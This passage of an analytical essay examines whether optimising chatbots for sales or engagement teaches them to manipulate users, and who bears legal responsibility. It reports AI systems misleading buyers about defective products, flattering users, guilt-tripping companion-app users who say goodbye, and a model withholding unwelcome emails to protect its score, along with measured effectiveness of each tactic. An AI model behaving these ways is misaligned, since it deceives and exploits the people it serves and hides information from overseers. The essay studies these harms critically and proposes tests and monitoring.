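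The evidence that optimising for sales can produce manipulation is fairly direct. In El and Zou's experiments, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and simulated audience, though several of the rises were no larger than the variation between runs. The increases in the courtroom game were far larger, especially with an audience that was hard to persuade. These results justify calling manipulation predictable when a system is rewarded only for the outcome, customers cannot easily check its claims, and it faces no penalty for false ones. The case is much weaker if the company counts returns and complaints against a sale, because some lies would then lower the score. None of these studies measured purchases people made with their own money, so the likely size of the effect in a real shop is unknown.

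The experimental evidence is weaker for engagement. Among the same eight combinations, training for likes increased disinformation in three and reduced it in five, while unsafe encouragement rose in five and fell in three. The therapy and booking experiments rewarded approval, which is related to time spent but not the same. The Chai and Meta studies, which did raise engagement among real people, report how long or how deeply people engaged but not whether the chatbots manipulated them. Published training experiments therefore do not establish that rewarding longer conversations usually teaches a chatbot to make people feel guilty.

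Companion apps nevertheless meet the conditions unusually well, especially the third, because an app that remembers its users has a lot of information about which of them are lonely. A company that rewards longer conversations, with nothing to offset that reward, has good reason to expect tactics like this. How much it is at fault also depends on what it could have done to find and prevent them.

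## What systems in use have done

Products in use can show whether manipulation appears outside experiments, but finding out why is harder. Researchers who train a model know what they rewarded and can compare the result with an untrained copy. Someone who studies ChatGPT or Replika from outside sees only how the product behaves and usually has to guess what its maker optimised. A case supports the argument about optimisation only if it shows which measure the company was trying to increase and gives some reason to think this caused the behaviour.

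### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT that flattered users. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not working as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

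In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI put part of the blame on the new reward from users' ratings, and called this explanation an early assessment. The update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI said each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined.

The flattery appeared quickly after the update, which is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but not that the ratings were responsible. To show that, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two, and neither post reports such a test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, which a reward added in April cannot explain.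 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest.

The investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, also describes another kind of optimisation. OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the April update, kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on a sample of users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. The rate of return had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

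This resembles Chai's selection among drafted replies, except that people at OpenAI chose among whole models and had been warned about the one they picked. A company can therefore optimise for return visits even if nothing in training rewards them. It would also find it hard to say that the system learned the result on its own, since its staff made the final decision. It is less certain how much return visits counted in OpenAI's decision. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its trials measure, but the only reason it gives for launching the update is that trial users had responded well. A spokeswoman told the reporters that OpenAI looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

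OpenAI's other tests were badly suited to finding the problem. Its general tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of those it ran before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. The safety tests that could stop a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy also affects users who mean no harm and have no reason to complain about being flattered.

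Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems with personality or deception block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and publish the known limitations of its updates. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025 and was less flattering. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

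Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Flattery may well have been bringing people back, but in the same message the head of ChatGPT also described intense competition, which could have limited growth regardless of the model's tone.

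The harm to users is even harder to attribute. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have crises during conversations whatever it said, and the count doesn't establish how many crises it caused or made worse. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because heavy use harms people or because people who are already struggling talk to chatbots more.

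### Manipulative goodbyes

Manipulative behaviour in companion apps is easy to observe, but its origin is unknown. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Across all six, 374 of 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative.

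Only the apps' replies were real in what the abstract calls "1,200 real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short conversation, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye. To estimate how often real people say goodbye to chatbots, they searched separate collections of conversations and found farewells in 23% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and about 12% of those on Flourish. If people say goodbye as often on the five manipulative apps, between 4% and 9% of conversations there would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The share would be higher among the most engaged users, since farewells appeared in more than half of the longest conversations.

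The researchers measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five lines from the audit. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing either one of the same lines or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

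| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in role play | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
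| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. According to the abstract, they raised engagement by up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by close to that much. The most effective tactic multiplied time spent by about six. The line closest to the invented companion's plea, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", added less than half a minute.

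Much of the extra engagement also came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least one more message. In three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, with some reassuring the chatbot. Each of those messages would count as engagement in a server log.

Users stayed longest when a character hinted that there was something left to say, yet this made them no more inclined to give up the app or warn others about it. Characters that claimed to need the user or grabbed the user's arm provoked much more resentment. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would hear about these characters but miss the tactic that kept people longest.

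Nobody has shown whether the apps learned these tactics or whether someone, possibly a user on some apps, wrote them in. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and the researchers picked popular characters at random on Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie. A character that a user wrote as a possessive boyfriend will probably object when someone leaves the chat.

De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulation by Flourish, which they take as support for their view that an app's design purpose affects its behaviour. They may be right, but Flourish differs from the other apps in other ways too. A public benefit corporation runs it, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study, so this one app cannot show which difference mattered.

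Lines such as "You're leaving already?" were the most common tactic, though they were among the least effective. Hints held people more than twice as long, so they should have been the most common if training to increase time spent had closely shaped the goodbyes. The mix of tactics fits imitation of human writing, or characters written to be clingy, at least as well as it fits optimisation. The researchers do not discuss this, and it is only a clue, since a short paid experiment may not show what holds a long-term user.

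### Agreement in current models

Sycophancy continued after the GPT-4o update. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a March 2026 study in *Science* that found 11 AI models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than a human would. The study, which had 2,405 participants, also found that sycophantic replies could leave people more convinced they were right and less likely to take responsibility or try to settle a disagreement.

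That second result bears directly on manipulation. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, easy agreement can make her worse at judging her own conduct, even if the chatbot tells her nothing false. The finding doesn't explain why the models are sycophantic, but sycophancy appeared across 11 models, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be training on ratings, the politeness of human writing, or both.

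There is better evidence for one possible cause, which is training models to sound friendly. Sen also describes an April 2026 study in *Nature* of five models trained to sound warmer and friendlier. They became less accurate on several tasks, including medical knowledge, and more likely to endorse false beliefs. Agreement with false beliefs was a side effect of the training, so a company that wants a friendly chatbot could get the same result without optimising for engagement.

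Newer models can also do much better than GPT-4o did. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer, and that the research group Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measured whether the model's replies were manipulative separately from whether they changed people's minds, since manipulation can fail and honest replies can also persuade.

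Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then talked with Gemini, which had secret instructions to push them towards one option. One version of the instructions also required specific manipulative tactics. Another gave only the goal and prohibited deceiving anyone. A control group read cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their final view, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign.

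In the policy conversations, another language model checked Gemini's replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. A business that tells a chatbot to win customers over may therefore get some manipulation even if it also tells the chatbot to be honest. The study cannot show that the goal caused the manipulation, because the control group had no chatbot and the study did not measure how often Gemini uses these tactics without a goal.

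More manipulation often did not make Gemini more successful. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed people's views more than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the version given only a goal. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already held, but not at reversing one or getting people to stake money. In the health conversations, the version given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants in India reacted differently from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison.

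People changed their minds less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it attacked other groups. Guilt may put people off, or the model may use guilt when someone is already resisting. Claims of need were the weakest tactic in the companion experiment, which makes the first explanation a little more plausible. Either way, a company that optimises for results will not necessarily end up with a chatbot that makes people feel guilty, because guilt may not work. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or romance, where guilt might work better.

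### Differences between tasks

A model that behaves honestly in one product may not do so in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six recent models in 13,590 simulated scenarios across six tasks, including bargaining, selling and sorting email. A model's rank for manipulation in one task barely predicted its rank in another. For example, the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. The average correlation between the first five tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

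The figure probably overstates how inconsistent the models are. With only six models in each ranking, correlations of 0.5 in either direction arise easily by chance. The tasks also measure different things. One scores a model as exploitative if it contributes little to a common fund, which is selfish but hardly manipulation. Another measures how far the model moves simulated jurors towards a false claim it was told to defend. The results still give a deployer good reason not to rely on a developer's test from another setting.

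The sales task is the closest to a real product. The model knew a product's features and defects, and a scripted buyer asked it five factual questions. Product quality affected the share of false or misleading answers more than three times as much as the instructions or stated rewards did. Models misled the buyer more often when an honest answer would have lost the sale. A shop that tests its assistant only on good products would therefore learn little about how honestly it describes bad ones.

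In the email task, the model sorted a manager's inbox under a hidden instruction implying that passing on certain messages, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never held them back. Llama 3.3 70B held back important messages on the unwelcome topic about 20 percentage points more often than other important messages, even when it was instructed not to treat them differently.

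Zaman and colleagues also conclude that telling a model what it will be judged on has no effect on its behaviour, whereas a penalty built into the task does. In bargaining, most of the models nearly stopped lying once the penalty for lying exceeded the possible gain. If that holds in real products, a deployer who writes "user satisfaction is your main metric" into a model's prompt affects its behaviour much less than one who trains it on satisfaction. The first conclusion holds only on average, because in the email task Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as to changes in what their instructions allowed.

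*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the assistant had a hidden objective and GPT-4o played the user. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored clearly higher for manipulation than the rest. GPT-5.4 scored lower than those four despite comparable general ability, so a highly capable model need not be especially manipulative.

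The simulated users in this test lost their independent judgement most when the assistant used emotional blackmail or encouraged dependence. Google DeepMind's human participants changed their minds less when Gemini appealed to guilt. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that simulated users may not respond to manipulation as people do. A system trained on them could learn tactics that work poorly on people and miss ones that work well.

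### What use adds to the laboratory

The training experiments showed that a model can learn to exploit users who reward influence that is bad for them, but left open whether real people reward such influence. Evidence from products and human participants shows that they sometimes do. Trial users preferred the version of ChatGPT that flattered them, and people kept writing to an AI companion that hinted at a secret, even though the hint didn't make the conversation more enjoyable.

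The evidence for these two halves of the argument comes from different systems, and no published case connects them by comparing one commercial product with and without the engagement reward. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because they lack the training records and the earlier versions. Companies have both, and they already run most of the test whenever they try out several versions of a chatbot on their users. To complete it, they would have to train one version without the engagement reward and count manipulative replies as well as return visits.

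## What developers can foresee and prevent

Nobody at the companion company could have predicted the exact words its app would use to sound hurt when users said goodbye. That excuses the company only if responsibility requires such precise foresight and the company was not at fault for knowing so little.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent. The lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and suffered severe burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in his favour. The court reasoned that the workers should have expected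 that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and a lamp did burn him, though in a surprising way.

American courts generally take a similar approach to negligence. Under it, the companion company needed only to foresee that a system rewarded for long conversations might play on users' feelings to stop them leaving, not that it would produce a line about sitting in the dark.

Liability depends heavily on how a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a cauldron of very hot liquid. Nobody knew that the lid had soaked up moisture, which turned to steam and made the liquid erupt over a man standing some distance away. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and awarded him no compensation.

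A company's lawyers will therefore describe the harm as narrowly as they can, and the user's lawyers as broadly as they can. A sensible way to choose between these descriptions is to ask which danger made care necessary. The workers should have guarded the lamps because lamps burn people. Similarly, the company should check a reward for length because people sometimes stay for reasons that are bad for them, such as guilt about suffering that does not exist. Some harms may fall outside that description. If a user came to believe his AI companion had chosen him for a secret mission, a company that had expected only guilt and lost sleep could argue that this was a different kind of harm, at least before newspapers reported such cases among ChatGPT users.

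### When ignorance is a fault

People who didn't know they were causing harm usually have an excuse, unless their ignorance was their own fault. Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. He meant well, but he had not read a recent medical journal that warned of the danger. Smith, a philosopher, calls this kind of earlier failure a "benighting act" because it leaves a person in the dark about the risks of what they do later.

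The companion company could keep itself ignorant by rewarding long conversations without asking what makes them long, or by not assigning anyone to read the logs. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following blame from a harm back to an earlier choice of this kind. The same reasoning applies to the driver with epilepsy, though her earlier choice led to a loss of control over the car rather than a lack of knowledge.

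Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice still requires that the company could have foreseen the harm when it made that choice. If nobody could then have expected a reward for length to produce anything worse than long-winded replies, the company is not to blame for choosing it. However, the company makes that choice again each time it retunes the app, with more logs and research available, so ignorance that excused it one year may not excuse it the next.

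A manager who suspects that the app pleads with users and tells her staff not to look is reckless, because she knows of the risk and ignores it. If the possibility never crossed her mind, she is at most negligent. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has argued that people are rarely to blame for such ignorance. In his view, if she didn't read the logs because she didn't realise she should, she is to blame for that only if an earlier fault led to her ignorance. Blame must eventually trace back to someone doing what they knew was wrong, which may never have happened.

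Rosen may be right about how harshly to judge her as a person. But applying his argument to companies would perversely give the best excuse to a firm that never taught its staff to think about users' welfare. Negligence law avoids this problem because its test is what a reasonable person in her position would have realised.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that designers should ensure, before any harm happens, that at least one person who designs or uses a system properly understands both how it works and what is morally at stake in its effects. They call this "tracing". At the companion company, an engineer may know exactly how the reward works while only the support staff know how lonely the users are. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, the company fails this requirement before the app first acts hurt when a user says goodbye. Cavalcante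 Siebert and colleagues also want a person's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. An engineer who reports the pleas to a manager who ignores her would bear little further responsibility.

### Hindsight, specialists and small firms

Harm looks more predictable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood. Three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others were told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and most of them called the city negligent. Anyone who has read about manipulative goodbyes may similarly find it obvious that rewarding longer conversations could produce them. It is fairer to judge a company by how likely the harm looked when it chose the reward, and documents from that time are better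 evidence of this than anyone's later opinion.

A user would be excused for not knowing of a danger that only a few researchers had recognised, but the law expects more of specialist businesses. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. A company that tunes language models for engagement should likewise follow research on the effects of such tuning, though nobody can expect it to act on every new paper within a week. European product law handles the question of what a company should have known through a separate defence based on the state of scientific knowledge.

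Small firms have a stronger objection, because they build on models whose training they cannot inspect. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an employer that buys software to score video interviews and gets no explanation of how the scores are computed. But the companion company chose the reward itself, and its staff can read the app's goodbye messages without knowing how the developer trained the original model.

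The company also can't assume that the developer will check the tuned version. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for dropping the requirement to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use) from its updated safety framework. That framework concerns severe dangers, so even the old requirement might not have covered guilt trips.

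### What developers' documents show

OpenAI treated persuasion as a danger before most of the training experiments on manipulation existed. The company introduced its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The first version covered persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously.

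On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the risks it wanted to study further.

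An AI companion's guilt trips would fail at least two of the five tests, because each guilt trip does little harm and the harm builds up slowly. A risk can therefore be easy to foresee even if the framework leaves it out. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the risk of persuasion, since it reassigned persuasion to other policies.

*Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Model Spec of 12 February 2025, in which OpenAI wrote that its assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)". Ten weeks later, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of behaviour, though it may not have expected it from that particular update.

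Google DeepMind published the first two versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and February 2025. The third version, published on 22 September 2025, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so add to harm on a severe scale. Google sets such thresholds by looking for "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It doesn't know which sentences a future model will produce, so it tries to foresee kinds of harm.

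But the framework would probably not catch a clingy AI companion. Google treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a persuasive model against the public. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, but not for manipulation. Google fully reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, which Google judges partly by general benchmarks. Tuning that made a model clingier without making it more capable might never trigger that assessment. Google says its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework, but outsiders have little means of checking this. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

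The documents that accompany new models can also omit the information deployers need most. Google published some results of its manipulation tests with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, but the figures on how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't appear until the 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues.

OpenAI came closer to addressing the companion's problem in the Model Spec of 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people most need them. The passage describes how a model should behave but does not commit OpenAI to stop rewarding approval. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document.

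These documents are good evidence that large developers knew AI systems might manipulate people. They are weaker evidence that anyone expected the systems to learn manipulation from ordinary product metrics, because the safety frameworks mostly concern deliberate misuse. OpenAI's early warning about sycophancy and the published research are stronger evidence of that.

### Precautions for a companion app

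In negligence cases, courts compare the burden of a precaution with the danger it would reduce. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the companion company is deciding whether to test how its app responds to goodbyes before releasing it, and estimates a one in twenty chance that the app has learned to plead with users to stay. If it has, 5,000 users an evening will get a reply that sounds hurt. Suppose one in ten of them loses half an hour of sleep, which she values at a dollar. The loss would be $500 an evening, or about $180,000 a year. At a one in twenty chance, the expected loss is about $9,000 a year. Reading 3,000 test replies at ten seconds each would take a little over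 eight hours. These numbers are invented, but they show that skipping a short test can be careless even when the estimated risk is low and nothing has gone wrong yet.

Product liability law in many American states requires the injured person to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. The company may object that any such design would reduce its revenue. This is a fair objection if the new design makes the app less useful or more expensive to run. But the company should not be able to count the loss of income from people who stayed only because they felt guilty as a burden, because that income comes from the harm itself.

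The company could cap the reward for conversation length or drop it. It could instead reward replies that users did not ask to replace, which in Chai's published test raised retention about twice as much as rewarding continued conversation. A company that wanted loyal users could hardly call this design infeasible, although users may also accept flattery without complaint. Dropping the length reward would not remove manipulation that the model had learned from human writing, and it would achieve little if managers then chose between versions of the app by how long people stayed.

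The company could keep rewarding the app for each message but cap the reward by not counting messages after the user's first goodbye. Suppose a user writes 30 messages and says good night. Without the cap, the conversation scores 30 if the app replies "Sleep well", but 34 if the app sounds hurt and she writes four more messages. With the cap, it scores 30 either way, so pleading gains nothing. The cap would do little harm, except that it would ignore messages from users who happily resume a conversation after a goodbye. But the app could still learn to prevent the goodbye, for instance by beginning a confession when the user seems tired. Capping the score at 30 messages a day would be cruder, because pleading would still raise the score when a user wanted to leave after ten.

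If a companion app pleads with users to stay, the company could ask them the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed. Suppose 80% normally say yes, but pleading cuts this to 40% among the 2% of users who are easily swayed. The overall average would fall by only 0.8 points, so the company would need about 40,000 answers for each version of the app to detect the change reliably. If one user in twenty replied, it would have to ask 800,000 people per version. If it knew which users were easily swayed, about 25 answers from them per version would be enough. The survey would still miss harm to people who had given up the app and to those who were grateful to the companion for keeping them awake. If the company began training the app on the answers, the app might learn to influence them too.

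**Testing on vulnerable users.** Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured small changes in belief and behaviour among people recruited through crowd-working platforms. The companion company likewise can't ethically test whether pleading hurts lonely users by having its app plead with them. It can instead simulate users with lonely life stories and read what the app tells them. Akbulut and colleagues note that testers can reliably record a model's behaviour before release, and they list DarkBench, a test published in 2025 that covers sycophancy and tactics for keeping users.

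Such tests have to be large enough to catch rare replies. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each app, which is almost certainly enough to reveal the problem if one reply in twenty sounds hurt. If the app pleads only with certain users and one reply in a thousand sounds hurt, 200 goodbyes have an 18% chance of catching it, and the company needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Even 3,000 would miss a plea that depends on months of shared memories, unless the testers gave their simulated users similar histories.

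**Monitoring after release.** Real users do have those histories. If the company checked one goodbye in a hundred, it would read 1,000 an evening and find about 50 hurt replies on the first night. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most advanced models adds about 20% to its computing, but checking a sample of goodbyes should take far less. The harm to privacy is a bigger concern, because a person or a program has to read intimate conversations. Monitoring also comes too late for the first users, and it can miss tactics nobody has thought to look for.

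A careful company could afford to stop counting engagement after a user's first goodbye, test the system before release, and check a sample of conversations afterwards. If a new manipulative tactic still got through, the company's claim that it could not have known would be much more believable.

### How foreseeability has changed

Before 2024, a specialist could foresee the general danger of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues had described the incentive to manipulate in 2023, and OpenAI was tracking persuasion by the end of that year. But the experiments in which a language model learned to pick out the few users susceptible to manipulation came later. A company that released a companion app in 2023 should have checked how it responded when a user said goodbye, as part of ordinary product testing. It would have had a good excuse for missing pleas to stay that the app made only to a small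 minority of users.

After Williams and colleagues published their experiments in November 2024, developers who trained models on users' approval should have known within months that such training can produce manipulation. Small deployers had less reason to read that research. But OpenAI publicly explained the GPT-4o episode in spring 2025, and later that year the audit by De Freitas and colleagues described how named companion apps responded manipulatively when users said goodbye. By the end of 2025, a companion-app company could not plausibly claim to be surprised by such responses. No experiment has shown that rewarding longer conversations usually produces guilt trips, but a serious risk that was easy to check for is enough for negligence.

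Once a company has found in its logs that its companion acts hurt when users say goodbye, it can no longer call this behaviour unforeseeable, and what matters is how quickly it acts. If it stops rewarding the companion for making people stay within a few weeks of the discovery, it may deserve little blame for the harm done in that time. It also has reason to expect other tactics. If it penalises guilt and the companion then starts hinting at secrets, the company cannot claim to be surprised, because it knows that it is still rewarding whatever makes people stay.

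## How American courts have treated engagement design and chatbots

American courts are now hearing claims that companies harmed people by designing digital products, including chatbots, to hold their attention. Few of these cases have reached trial. In most, the judge has gone no further than ruling on the company's request to dismiss the claim. To decide that request, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. If the judge refuses to dismiss, the case continues, but the plaintiff has not yet proved the allegations.

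Companies usually begin their defense with two federal protections: Section 230, which limits their liability for other people's content, and the First Amendment, which protects many of a publisher's choices about what to print. A company can rely on either without explaining how its system learned its behavior.

### Design decisions and publishing decisions

K.G.M., a young woman known in court by her initials, sued several social media companies in California in 2023. She said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications for her compulsive use and the harm to her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, denied wrongdoing, pointed to their parental controls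 and screen-time tools, and argued that many things besides design affect online behavior.

The defendants also relied on Section 230. Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that it protects a platform's decisions about publishing but not about design. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) lists beauty filters, engagement maximisation and failures to check ages among the design decisions. A federal appeals court had already drawn this distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), when it let parents sue, after a fatal car crash, over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court reasoned that a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher.

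On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half of it in compensatory damages and half in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jurors could find malice without believing that anyone wanted to hurt her. A companion chatbot company could face the same accusation if its managers read messages in which the chatbot sounded hurt when users said goodbye, and let it keep sending them.

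Both companies asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports. On 9 June, Kuhl refused a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Meta said it expected to win on appeal, and Google said it would appeal too.

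The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Its outcome does not bind other juries. More than 3,300 related cases were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court.

The jury did not have to decide who is responsible for what an algorithm learned. Engineers deliberately built the endless scroll and the notifications. The recommendations depend partly on training, but the award does not separate their effect from the effect of the other features. The verdict would therefore help the companion's user more with a claim about the decision to reward long conversations than with a claim about the pleas the app learned as a result.

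### The criticism that design claims punish speech

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks a platform's design can't be separated from its content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with all its usual features but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, and concludes that the features do harm only through the posts they deliver. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the distinction between design and content "illusory" because a platform's settings are editorial decisions about how to present other people's posts.

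If they are right, the K.G.M. jury punished the companies for something close to editing. A newspaper also puts its most gripping story on the front page to keep people reading, and a jury could not make it pay damages for that. Masnick fears that plaintiffs will also use the theory against small forums and search engines, since every website must decide how to arrange what users post.

Masnick's paint example shows only that interesting posts are necessary for the harm. The features may be necessary too. Suppose a teenager watches videos until two in the morning when autoplay is on and goes to bed at midnight when it is off. The same videos are available on both nights, so autoplay accounts for the two extra hours.

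Goldman's objection is harder to answer, at least for recommendations, because a platform that chooses the next video is choosing content. A midnight notification that only tells a child to come back is easier to treat as design. Kuhl told the jurors repeatedly not to consider content, but users never encounter recommendations without it, and an appeals court may doubt that jurors could judge the recommendations separately.

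Design and content are even harder to separate with a chatbot. Rewarding the companion for long conversations is a design decision, and it helped produce the line about sitting in the dark, which is content. But Section 230 should protect the companion company less than it protects Instagram, because the company's own system generated the line.

### Recommendations as the platform's own expression

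A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after attempting a dangerous challenge she had seen on TikTok. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok, alleging that its algorithm had put a video of the challenge in the girl's "For You" feed and that the company knew such videos were reaching children. TikTok relied on Section 230, and a trial judge dismissed the case.

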